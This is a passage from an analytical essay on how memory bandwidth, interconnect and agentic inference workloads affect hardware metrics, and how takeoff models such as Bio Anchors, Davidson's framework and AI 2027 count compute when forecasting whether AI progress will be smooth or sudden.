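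Comparisons usually favour the new chip here, because engineers spend their time on the hardware that customers are buying. Kimi K3 is an extreme case. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, but a server of eight H200s has only 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the operator has to split the model across servers. Quilici and colleagues add that the programmers had not tuned their software to run this model on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Both problems contribute to Nvidia's 80-fold figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, fits in one H200 server, and Nvidia's figure for it is 15-fold.

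Storage can also replace some of the missing memory. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which a server of eight B300s handled 512 coding sessions for eight hours. With old caches kept on shared solid-state drives, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens as it did without them. Without the drives, 60 per cent of its prefill work was reprocessing text. An operator with older chips could also add such drives and would probably recover part of the difference.

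### Whether today's workload exaggerates the jump

The new racks are especially well suited to long coding sessions and trillion-parameter models. Few customers wanted either when the H100 came out. Quilici and colleagues date the rapid growth of agentic work to November 2025. Developers also choose model sizes partly based on what current hardware can serve.

The step is much smaller on an older workload. AIwire (2025) reported that a GB200 rack had up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 server on Llama 3.1 405B, but the rack has 72 chips and the server eight, so the gain per chip was about 3.3 times. Software alone had made the H100 1.5 times as fast on another Llama model in a year. IFP, a think tank, estimated that inference would cost Chinese laboratories between one and five times as much on H200s as on Blackwell chips, depending on the workload.

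The generational step can be small for jobs that do a lot of arithmetic per byte, such as training. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports more than ten times the throughput per watt for agents but at most twice the performance in training.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation. They can compare prices using the basket of goods people bought in the first year or the basket people buy now, and one standard solution is to take the geometric mean of the two results. With the Llama result of 3.3 as the old basket and the AgentPerf result of 41 agents per GPU as the new one, the geometric mean is about 12. This is only an illustration, because the two tests used different software and slightly different Blackwell chips.

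Today's workload, agentic coding, is the right choice for estimating how many agents the world can run. It is a biased test of smoothness, because Epoch AI chose it after the new chips had come out and the industry had adapted to them. AI Impacts avoids obscure measures constructed to contain a jump. Agentic coding is not obscure, but a fair test would also need scores for the A100 and V100 on the same work, and a V100 server might not be able to do it at all.

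### From one chip to the world's stock

The world replaces its chips gradually. Li estimates that agentic capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At the growth rate of 8-bit arithmetic, 2.6-fold a year, that rise would have taken 1.6 years. If that rate stands in for the earlier trend in agentic capacity, the year included a discontinuity equal to about seven months of extra progress.

A simple model shows how gradual purchases have this effect. Suppose all chips in use are H100s and the stock's total arithmetic speed grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly additions. Then a new chip appears with ten times the agentic capacity per unit of arithmetic, as the index implies for the GB300 (25 ÷ 2.5). Its share of purchases rises evenly from zero to 100 per cent over eight quarters, and nobody retires an old chip. If x is the new chip's share of the stock's arithmetic,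 then

agentic capacity = total arithmetic × (1 + 9x)

| Years after launch | New chip's share of the stock | Arithmetic (start = 1) | Agentic capacity (start = 1) | Capacity growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 21% | 2.5 | 7.2 | 7.2-fold |
| 2 | 59% | 6.3 | 40 | 5.5-fold |
| 3 | 84% | 15.6 | 133 | 3.4-fold |
| 4 | 93% | 39 | 368 | 2.8-fold |

Growth is fastest in the first year and then falls back towards 2.5-fold. Even in the fastest quarter, capacity rises by only about 70 per cent. If all buyers had switched on the first day, it would have risen 3.6-fold in that quarter. The new chip eventually puts agentic capacity two and a half years ahead of where the old chips would have taken it, but this lead builds over several years.

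Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6-fold growth falls between the model's growth figures for its second and third years, which is reasonable for a stock of chips partway through a change of generation. By January 2026, the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Li also expects the pace to slow. The match is only approximate because the real stock includes TPUs and other chips that the model leaves out.

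When purchases grow fast, the change is sharper because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the total number of chips stayed constant and owners replaced a fifth of them each year, the same tenfold gain would take five years.

Supply can also be uneven across the whole market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled in one quarter of 2026. The trend is for quarterly additions to double every nine months, so this doubling would have come about half a year early.

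Individual buyers can still see the full generational step. A company that rents H100s can move its work to GB300s in a day. A laboratory that grows faster than the market also shifts to new chips sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a laboratory's total arithmetic grew that fast and it added only new chips, they would supply three quarters of its arithmetic after a year, and its agentic capacity would rise 31-fold.

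Buying new chips gradually does not smooth the initial jump in capacity for users who need a speed that the old chips could not reach. They have no usable capacity until the first new racks start running.

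## How takeoff models count hardware

The main models of AI takeoff describe hardware with a single number, usually operations per dollar or a count of H100-equivalents. Memory and interconnect affect the results only if the modeller accounts for them elsewhere, for example through a utilisation figure or a limit on chip production.

### From Bio Anchors to GATE

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2020 draft report known as Bio Anchors. She used comparisons with biological systems such as the human brain to estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation, based on the price of compute, willingness to spend, and progress in algorithms. Hardware enters the forecast through the price of compute. Cotra extrapolated past trends and assumed that FLOP per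 dollar would double every 2.5 years.

To convert a chip's speed into operations per dollar, Bio Anchors also assumes that the chip lasts two years and has a utilisation of about a third, meaning that it averages a third of its peak speed. On those assumptions, a $25,000 H100 supplies about 8e17 16-bit operations per dollar. Memory and interconnect affect this calculation through utilisation. A third is reasonable for training, where Meta reached about 40 per cent. But an H100 that decodes for one user reaches at most 0.34 per cent of its peak, so a dollar would buy only about a hundredth as many operations. Bio Anchors is about the cost of training, so this difference matters mainly if training includes a lot of decoding, as reinforcement learning does.

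Tom Davidson's framework of 2023 extends Bio Anchors to the speed of takeoff. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent. Davidson calls AI that can do practically all such tasks AGI. Open Philanthropy gives his central equation as

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP/$ × $ on FLOP

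Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks. In his simulations, getting from that AI to AGI takes a median of about three years.

Unlike Cotra, Davidson derives the price trend from research spending. His *Takeoff speeds report* finds that GPU FLOP per dollar grew 28 per cent a year from 2006 to 2022, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew 5.4 per cent a year. Each doubling of cumulative spending came with about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. In the model, FLOP per dollar at first doubles about every three years, then grows faster as companies spend more on research and AI does part of that research.

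*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to the model's production functions as capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. Memory bandwidth is not listed separately, so it has to act through one of these inputs.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, also uses effective compute, which grows with investment in chips and research. It divides this compute between training AI and running it. In *GATE review*, Greenblatt criticised the model's treatment of software research and asked whether AI could change how fast companies build chip factories. The second question concerns the number of chips rather than the balance of arithmetic and memory on each.

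### H100-equivalents in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI automates AI research during 2027. The scenario's hardware assumptions come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). The unit is based on total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules, and one H100e is a TPP of about 15,800. The count leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,000 and chips with too little performance for their silicon area.

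Dean expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. Memory is part of the production factor. Dean expects makers of HBM to double their output each year, but reduces the gain by a factor of 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make. He treats advanced packaging the same way. In this part of the forecast, the supply of HBM affects how many chips the industry can build, but its speed doesn't affect how many H100e each chip counts as.

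Dean's forecast of arithmetic capacity has held up well so far. It projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's sales data add up to 16.5 million by the end of that September. Li estimates that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, slightly faster than Dean's trend. But the number of agents the world could run grew 4.6-fold over that year, so a forecast in H100e would have missed more than half of the increase.

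The AI Futures Project's later model, the AI Futures Model, separates the compute a company uses for experiments from the compute it uses to automate research, and counts both in H100e. If all the chips are alike, one more H100e should be worth the same in both uses at the best split, because the company can move chips between them. But a company that owns both H100s and H20s gains by using the H20s to run agents and the H100s for training experiments, and a total in H100e leaves out that gain.

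### Adding bandwidth to Davidson's equation

A worked example in Davidson's report shows how much a bandwidth limit could matter. Suppose a weaker AI takes 1e30 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and AGI takes 1e36, a millionfold difference. Davidson assumes that spending grows 30 per cent a year, FLOP per dollar 40 per cent and software 40 per cent. These are continuous growth rates, which can be added together, so effective compute grows 110 per cent a year and

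time = ln(1,000,000) / 1.10 ≈ 12.6 years.

One way to include memory and links is to multiply the equation by utilisation. Constant utilisation shifts the dates of both AIs equally, so the time between them changes only if utilisation changes over time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, once links limit training, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips. If chip prices stay constant, spending 30 per cent more each year buys 30 per cent more chips, and utilisation falls by about 10 per cent a year.

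A modeller could replace FLOP per dollar with bandwidth per dollar, which doubled every three and a half years, or grew about 20 per cent a year, according to a rough estimate from Epoch AI's older data. Effective compute would then grow 90 per cent a year. This assumes that memory bandwidth limits the whole training run, which is too pessimistic for ordinary training.

Bandwidth can also be a separate input that starts to matter only when it runs short:

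hardware per dollar = min(FLOP/$, bandwidth/$ × operations per byte)

The result now depends on how much spare bandwidth there is at the start. The large matrix multiplication in the earlier roofline example did nine times as many operations per byte as needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. With that surplus and the growth rates above, bandwidth becomes the limit only after 11 years.

| How bandwidth or links enter | Growth of effective compute per year | Time from 1e30 to 1e36 |
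|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Davidson's example) | 110% | 12.6 years |
| Utilisation halves once | 110% | 13.2 years |
| Utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of chips | 100% | 13.8 years |
| Bandwidth per dollar replaces FLOP per dollar | 90% | 15.4 years |
| Separate input, fourfold surplus at the start | 110%, then 90% | 13.8 years |
| Separate input, ninefold surplus at the start | 110%, then 90% | 12.9 years |

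Even the most pessimistic row adds less than three years, because hardware prices are only one of three sources of growth. Part of the increase is unrelated to memory. Davidson's 40 per cent is an assumption for the example, while Epoch AI measured a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs, which is equivalent to 33 per cent. Changing only that rate would raise the answer to 13.4 years.

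The estimated prices of the A100 and B200 suggest that bandwidth per dollar grows much more slowly, by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate it would take 18 years. Better estimates are now possible because *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) tracks computing performance, memory size, bandwidth and release prices from the mid-2000s through 2025.

The worked example leaves out AI's contribution to research, which drives much of the growth in the full model and would also be weaker under a slower price trend. If bandwidth per dollar grew 20 per cent a year while cumulative research spending grew 5.4 per cent, each doubling of spending would bring 3.7 doublings of bandwidth per dollar, compared with 5.2 for FLOP per dollar. In Davidson's framework, AI that does all the cognitive work in hardware research can make hardware progress accelerate by itself if this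 number, multiplied by 0.7, exceeds 1. The 0.7 reflects his assumption that 30 per cent of the research depends on equipment. The product is 3.6 for FLOP per dollar and 2.6 for bandwidth per dollar, so progress could accelerate by either measure. If bandwidth per dollar grew 7 per cent a year, the product would be about 0.9, and each doubling would take longer than the last. But that result depends on two estimated chip prices four years apart, and Davidson expects the returns to research to decline in any case.

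### Whether processing performance is a good proxy for inference

Dean writes that processing performance is most relevant to training but "also a strong proxy for inference compute". In his section on AI research agents, however, he switches to memory bandwidth, which he calls the most direct measure of inference performance. He measures it in a second unit, the H100-bandwidth-equivalent, equal to 3.6 terabytes per second.

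The proxy works when arithmetic limits the job, as in prefill or in decode with large batches and small caches. It can also work when memory is the limit, provided all the chips have about the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed. Nvidia's main products fit this fairly well in Dean's figures, where the B200 has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of the H100 and 2.2 times the bandwidth. If such chips make up nearly all of the stock, its growth rate is similar whether it is measured in arithmetic speed or bandwidth.

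Counting hardware by arithmetic speed, in H100-equivalents (H100e), can understate the output of specialised chips on memory-limited jobs. An H20 counts as a seventh of an H100, though it decodes slightly faster for a single user. Dean's forecast includes an inference chip that the leading AI company designs for 2027, equivalent to 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in bandwidth. A forecaster who used only H100e would expect half the output that the chip's bandwidth allows on a memory-limited job.

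Neither unit includes memory capacity or the links between chips. The GB300 rack benefits from both, and each of its chips equals about 25 H100s for running agents on the Inference Performance Index. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic speed, each chip equals only 2.5 H100s.

Dean calculates two extreme ways to run a model with 10 trillion weights on his 2027 chip. At one extreme, he runs as many copies as possible, fitting 5 terabytes of 4-bit weights and 11 terabytes of KV caches onto each chip, enough for 440 copies. Each step reads all 16 terabytes at 720 terabytes per second, which takes 22 milliseconds, so each copy produces 45 tokens per second. The arithmetic for 440 tokens requires 8.8 quadrillion operations, which also takes 22 milliseconds at the chip's peak 4-bit speed of about 395 quadrillion operations per second. Processing performance is therefore a good proxy in this case, and with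 8-bit arithmetic it would be the limit.

This result depends on each copy having a small key-value cache. With the number of layers, width and context length that Dean assumes, a full set of 4-bit keys and values would take about 250 gigabytes per copy, but he allows only 25. A design that shares or compresses the keys and values could reduce the cache to that size. Without such a design, only 44 copies would fit, and memory reads would take about ten times as long as the arithmetic.

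At the other extreme, ten chips share one model and run ten copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds per step and memory reads take 0.74. Dean assumes the links between the chips are fast enough not to matter, but the model has 250 layers. If each layer needs three exchanges at 1.5 microseconds each, as Davies and colleagues assume for larger groups of chips, the delay would add 1.1 milliseconds per step and reduce the speed to about 540 tokens per second. At 0.2 microseconds, their figure for small groups, the speed would be about 1,100 tokens per second.

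Dean's forecast for early 2027 averages 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second, so each step takes 4.3 milliseconds. The longer delay would lengthen each step by about a quarter. Dean says he is fairly confident that communication would not change his results much. That seems right for this average but not for the fastest setting.

### Proposals for other measures

Around 2015, AI Impacts proposed traversed edges per second (TEPS) as a measure of communication. The measure comes from the Graph500 benchmark, in which a supercomputer searches a large network of points by following the connections, or edges, between them. The search needs little arithmetic but many scattered memory reads and messages. AI Impacts treated neurons as points, synapses as edges and nerve signals as traversals, and estimated the human brain's performance at between 18 and 640 trillion TEPS.

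This gives forecasters a second way to compare brains and computers that doesn't depend on FLOP. It suits language models less well because a chip reads a model's weights in long, predictable sequences, so it can read data from memory far faster than it would in a search that jumps from place to place.

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) noted that the Bio Anchors approach used only one hardware metric, FLOP/s per dollar. Its other two factors, spending and algorithmic efficiency, do not depend on hardware. Heim argued that computing performance is more than FLOP/s and discussed metrics for logic, memory and interconnect separately. Separate metrics make a slow component visible, but forecasting when a capability will arrive still requires deciding how to combine the three. The roofline model does this for a single job, and an economy-wide model would also need a forecast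 of which jobs people will run.

Shafiq and Biewer go further in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, calling for a separate scaling model for each type of chip that covers its architecture, design, manufacture and deployment. They include deployment because running prefill and decode on separate hardware, for example, raises utilisation without changing any chip's peak figures.

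Their approach could reveal an approaching jump that a chart of average FLOP/s would hide, such as a new memory design ready for mass production. But it would be laborious and add many uncertain assumptions. If most buyers keep choosing Nvidia GPUs, correcting for bandwidth, memory capacity and group size might capture most of the benefit.

### What the models may already absorb

Modellers can argue that their utilisation figures already account for memory and interconnect limits. Dean assumes 40 per cent utilisation for training and estimates about 10 per cent for OpenAI's inference in 2024, which allows for the lower efficiency of decode. But a constant figure for training can't show utilisation falling as training runs grow. Dean applies 40 per cent to a run of 2e28 FLOP, about the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation to start falling on H100s. The figure may still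 be reasonable, because his run lasts nearly a year rather than their three months and uses newer chips in larger groups.

Davidson defends his method on the grounds that it is calibrated on past data. His report takes an "outside view", extrapolating from how research spending has affected FLOP per dollar without examining particular technologies. It also assumes that improvements become harder to find. This approach is sensible when nobody knows which technologies will succeed, but his data measure the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, so they cannot capture changes in how much of that speed a model can use.

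Data on training runs are better in this respect, because they count operations chips performed. *Takeoff speeds update* put Epoch AI's newer figures for training compute and algorithmic progress into Davidson's model. Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. At the faster rate, the millionfold increase in the worked example would take 5.6 years instead of 15. The original model's error in overall growth was therefore much larger than any of the bandwidth corrections in the table.

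Davidson's measure of software progress can miss improvements that reduce memory reads. He counts software as having doubled when developers need half as many FLOP for the same result, and he bases the rate partly on how fast the compute needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test has fallen. Grouped-query attention speeds up decoding by cutting memory reads, but it hardly changes the number of operations, so this measure would miss most of the gain. Latent attention would look like a step backwards because it does more arithmetic to read less memory.

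The multiplication in Davidson's equation also implies that a software improvement multiplies capability by the same factor at any scale. A reviewer of his report disputes this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. In one published comparison, transformers, which underlie today's language models, gained more from additional compute than the older LSTM design. The reviewer calculates that if this advantage kept growing from runs of 1e24 FLOP to runs of 1e36, the model would underestimate the benefit of switching to transformers by a factor of about 150. At 110 per cent growth a year, a factor of 150 corresponds to four and a half years, which is again more than the bandwidth corrections.

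Davidson's best reply on inference is that his model has so much compute for running AI that a large error hardly matters. He calculates that by the time a company can train AGI with 1e36 FLOP, it could run about 10 trillion copies. If memory limits made each copy need a hundred times as much hardware, the company could still run 100 billion.

The reply is weaker if AGI takes less compute to train. In another of Davidson's examples, training AGI takes 1e32 FLOP, and the company uses a tenth of its training hardware to run 100 million AGIs that work on software. At that point, doubling software efficiency takes about 4 million researcher-years, which the AGIs would finish in two weeks (Davidson says about a month). If inference reached only a quarter of the utilisation of training, as Dean's figures suggest, the doubling would take two months. If it reached only a hundredth, as when decoding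 for single users, the doubling would take four years.

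## Whether the choice of metric changes the case for a smooth takeoff

The argument for smooth progress claims that there will be no jump, and it bases this on the steady rise of FLOP/s per dollar. This claim is separate from the question of speed, such as whether AGIs would double software efficiency in two weeks or in four years. FLOP/s per dollar is the wrong trend to use for a job limited by memory. Replacing it with the right one can change the forecast's level, rate or shape, and these three changes differ greatly in size.

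### Level and rate

The usual metric can badly misstate the level of performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on GB300s in late 2025 bought 2.3 times the performance, measured as speed times bit length, of a dollar spent on H100s or H200s. A GB300 chip has about 3.8 times the performance of an H100, so it must cost about 1.6 times as much. If it does 25 times as much agentic work, as the index reported by Nexithon Technologies implies, a dollar buys about 15 times as much of that work. The usual metric then understates the gain by a factor of more than six, equal to almost five years of growth at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year.

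IFP would put the factor far lower, since it estimated that Blackwell has at most a fivefold cost advantage over the H200. It adds that the advertised 30-fold advantage ignores prices and compares the new chips' best case with the old chips' worst case.

If a metric misstates hardware capability by a constant factor, the start and end of takeoff move together, so the length of takeoff depends on the growth rate. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. His 10,000-fold gap between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AGI would take 5.7 years to cross at the lower rate and 2.0 at the higher one. If memory limits all of the work, and bandwidth per dollar grows 20 percentage points a year more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar, as in the worked example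 from his report, the times become 6.5 and 2.1 years. Takeoff is then ten months longer at the lower rate and about a month longer at the higher one.

Davidson's own uncertainty is larger than that. He puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at 50 per cent if training AGI takes around 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and at 70 per cent if it takes around 1e31 FLOP.

### Two smooth curves and their minimum

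If a job needs arithmetic and memory bandwidth in fixed proportions, its output is the smaller of the amounts that the two allow. When both inputs grow at constant rates, each amount is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and output follows the lower line. If the lines cross, the one that rises more slowly becomes the lower one, so output stays continuous but grows more slowly. Adding interconnect as a third line can add another slowdown. A change in which input is the limit can therefore slow progress, but it cannot speed it up or make it jump.

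The table shows a job that starts with twice the bandwidth it needs. Arithmetic speed grows by 40 per cent a year and bandwidth by 20 per cent, so bandwidth becomes the limit after four and a half years. In the last two columns, a new kind of memory doubles the bandwidth once, in year 6.

| Year | Arithmetic allows | Memory allows | Output | Growth in the past year | Output with the new memory | Growth in the past year |
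|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 40% | 3.8 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 30% | 5.0 | 30% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20% | 7.5 | 51% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 20% | 10.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 20% | 14.8 | 40% |

Doubling the bandwidth raises output in year 6 by only 26 per cent, because arithmetic speed then becomes the limit again. If the average growth of the first five years is taken as the past rate, AI Impacts' method puts year 6 less than four months ahead of trend. A jump in bandwidth can add more when memory has been the limit for longer. In year 8, the same doubling would raise output by 72 per cent.

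Besides a step in one of the inputs, only two things can produce a jump in this model. The first is a capacity threshold. Kimi K3's weights do not fit into a server of eight H200s, so an operator with only one such server gets no output from Kimi K3 until a bigger server arrives. The effect is weaker across the whole market, because other operators can join two old servers and developers can release smaller models. The second is a change in the work itself, which alters how much arithmetic and memory a unit of output needs.

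### Idle arithmetic as a reserve

The gap between the two curves is arithmetic that buyers have paid for and cannot use. If decode uses 10 per cent of a chip's arithmetic speed, a method that removes the memory limit can raise output at most tenfold. In general,

largest possible gain = 1 / share of arithmetic speed in use

The bound assumes that the arithmetic per token stays the same. A smaller model that gives equally good answers needs less arithmetic, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

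The table gives the bound for several batch sizes, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack. It again assumes requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, each needing 0.3 milliseconds of decode arithmetic. The columns for real servers use the efficiencies and the 5-millisecond delay per token that Epoch fitted to benchmark runs.

| Requests in the batch | Decode alone, peak speeds | With prefill, peak speeds | With prefill, real servers | Real servers, if the delay remains |
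|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 times | 7.1 times | 40 times | 1.6 times |
| 300 | 11 times | 2.6 times | 14 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 4.6 times | 1.05 times | 4.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 3,000 | 2.6 times | none | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |

The reserve shrinks quickly as batches grow, and mixing prefill into decode steps uses up most of what is left at peak speeds. It looks large again on real servers, but the last column shows that faster memory alone could release little of it. With 100 requests, each step takes about 8 milliseconds, 5 of which are delay. If the memory limit were removed, this delay would limit speed long before the arithmetic units were busy. The reserve is therefore 40-fold if engineers can fix every limit, but only 1.6-fold if they can fix just memory.

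Other studies of how busy the arithmetic units are give similar bounds. *LIMINAL* models them as at most 1 per cent busy for small batches, which leaves room for at least a hundredfold gain. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) profiled GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, on an H100 and found the tensor cores less than 16 per cent busy until each expert received enough tokens, which leaves room for at least a sixfold gain. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, arithmetic use stays below 20 per cent for most of each step, even with large batches. In the tests in *SLIM*, memory reads averaged close to 80 per cent of the available bandwidth, so better scheduling of the same reads could raise speed by no more than about a quarter. To use the rest of the idle arithmetic capacity, engineers have to make the model read fewer bytes or give it faster memory.

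Most gains engineers have achieved are well within these bounds. Speculative decoding at most doubles Kimi's total output. Software alone brought a 2.7-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, and a fivefold gain, according to NVIDIA.

The most extreme case comes from an investor's blog, Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026). In February 2026, AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per GPU. In May it reached 3,660, after programmers made three changes to an open-source serving program. By the same bound, a chip that became 19 times as fast can have been using at most about 5 per cent of its arithmetic speed before. Such a gain mostly reflects how poor the software was. It changed little for the overall market, because customers could already buy fast service on other chips.

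The same post quotes a SemiAnalysis measurement of DeepSeek-R1 on B200s, which produced 941 tokens per second per GPU in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Counting only output tokens, these rates use about 1.6 and 7 per cent of the chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed, so the rack could do about 14 times as much arithmetic. But if the chips also had to process eight input tokens for each output token, the rack could do only 1.6 times as much. Any estimate of the idle share should therefore specify whether it includes this input processing, known as prefill.

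Putting unused arithmetic speed to work gives a one-time gain. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a tenfold gain equals 8.3 years of progress, so even if every operator adopted the method on the same day, it would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Passing the threshold takes a gain of at least 16-fold, which is possible only where chips use about 6 per cent of their arithmetic speed or less, a level more typical of a lightly loaded server than a busy data centre.

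The effect on capability would also be smaller than the effect on output. If developers used a tenfold gain to produce longer answers, the trends McFadyen and colleagues measured imply about 12 more points on FrontierMath and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam.

They could instead run ten times as many AI researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson models bottlenecks in research with the substitution formula and sets ρ at −0.5, an elasticity of two thirds. By that formula, if AI does half of the research tasks by weight and people do the rest, ten times as much AI labour raises research output only 2.3-fold, and unlimited AI labour raises it fourfold. If AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, the tenfold increase raises output 8-fold. A reserve would therefore matter much more late in a takeoff, when AI does most of the tasks, than early on.

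### When the work changes

When reasoning models appeared in 2024, a model's capability came to depend partly on how many tokens it generates. This made decode speed more relevant to forecasting capability, even though the chips had not changed.

A forecaster who switches metrics at such a moment can create an apparent jump in computing capacity. Suppose an H100 spends 90 per cent of its time on jobs limited by arithmetic and 10 per cent on decode for single users. An H20 would take 6.2 times as long to do the same work, so it is worth 0.16 of an H100. If the shares are reversed, the H20 takes only 1.4 times as long and is worth 0.69. Switching from the first mix to the second therefore more than quadruples a company's stock of H20s in H100-equivalents, though the machines are the same and would do the old work no faster. To avoid this, the forecaster has to value the stock over its whole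 history using one mix, then repeat the calculation using the other.

Capability scores are a better test of whether the change also brought a real jump. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the record in June 2024 was 130.0, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so a gain of 12.7 points would have taken them about 25 months. It took six, a discontinuity of 1.6 years. At the slower rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 3 points a year, the discontinuity is 3.7 years. Both figures are far below ten years, though the intervals around the early scores are wide and nobody knows whether a point represents the same improvement at every level.

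The lasting change was in the slope, which has been 14 points a year since then. Hardware prices do not explain the timing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. The capability record rose in a straight line even though price-performance did not. This weakens the usual argument for smoothness, though its conclusion holds up, because progress seems to have been smooth for reasons other than smooth prices. Developers can offset a year of flat price-performance by spending more or by finding better training methods.

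The move to coding agents changed the inference workload again. SemiAnalysis describes serving agents as a systems problem, because the operator has to send each session to a server that already holds its KV cache, or quickly move the cache to another server. Older benchmarks used unrelated requests of fixed length and did not test this, so an operator could do well on them and still serve agents badly.

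The mix of work a laboratory runs can also change much faster than its stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If a job that uses 5 per cent of a laboratory's computing doubled every month and nothing else grew, it would use more than half of the total within five months. The laboratory would still have the chips best suited to the old mix, and replacing them would take years.

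### Three forecasts and the evidence for each

People who forecast with FLOP/s per dollar can argue that it is accurate enough over a decade. Cotra and Davidson both use it, and Dean calls processing performance a strong proxy for inference. In Epoch AI's older data, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth doubles about every 5.2 years, so over ten years the metric would overstate progress on memory-limited work by a factor of 3.8. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, as in Davidson's example (a continuous rate of 110 per cent), that error equals 1.2 years of growth. The error would be smaller if chip designers keep rebalancing their chips when one part falls behind, as Nvidia did with the B200.

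Epoch AI's work also supports this view. It modelled the growth of the world's inference capacity for short and for very long requests, and found that 3.4-fold a year, the rate it used for compute, described both well. But the model holds the chips' efficiency fixed, so it leaves out much of what larger groups of chips and better software can add. Li's estimate for agents, 4.6-fold growth against 2.6-fold for compute, shows how far off the metric can be in a single year. Over a decade, that difference would compound to a factor of 300. The metric is good enough only if growth slows, as Li expects.

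Fewer people openly argue that slow memory means a slower takeoff. The long-run trends that Gholami and colleagues measured favour this view, but they were writing about chips. Davidson comes closest to making the argument. He gives about a 40 per cent chance to a takeoff of more than five years, partly because hardware progress may be much harder by then, as chips approach the limits of the current paradigm, but he doesn't single out memory. An advocate could add that a takeoff depends on AI labour, and so on decode, the work that memory limits most. AI researchers might also improve arithmetic circuits faster than memory, whose supply depends on a few factories. If that widened the gap between their growth rates from 20 percentage points a year to 60, Davidson's 10,000-fold increase would take 9.1 years instead of 5.7 at his lower rate, and 2.3 instead of 2.0 at his higher one.

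This delay is serious if takeoff is slow and minor if it is fast. Recent data are mostly evidence against such a delay, because the world's memory bandwidth has kept pace with its arithmetic capacity, and capacity for running agents has grown faster than either. The case for a delay would be much more convincing if bandwidth per dollar stayed flat for two or three chip generations, especially if memory was not scarce at the time. A fall in utilisation as training runs approach 2e28 FLOP would also make it much more convincing.

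The opposite worry is that steps and reserves make sudden gains more likely than a smooth price curve suggests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve far more than FLOP/s indicates, but they do not forecast a jump in capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known proponent of the view that takeoff will be sudden, does expect a jump. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the jump could come from a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning and makes the arguments about compute irrelevant, a scenario in which memory bandwidth plays no part.

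The hardware version of the argument is strongest when applied to software, because a better serving program can reach every existing chip in days, while new chips arrive over several years. SemiAnalysis found that TileRT, a low-delay decode program, ran GLM-5 on one B200 server about three times as fast for each user as ordinary software did on a GB300 rack. If AI agents learned to write such programs for every model and chip, they could achieve in a few weeks the speed gains that would have taken human engineers years. By then AI might also be doing most of the research, and extra AI labour matters most at that stage.
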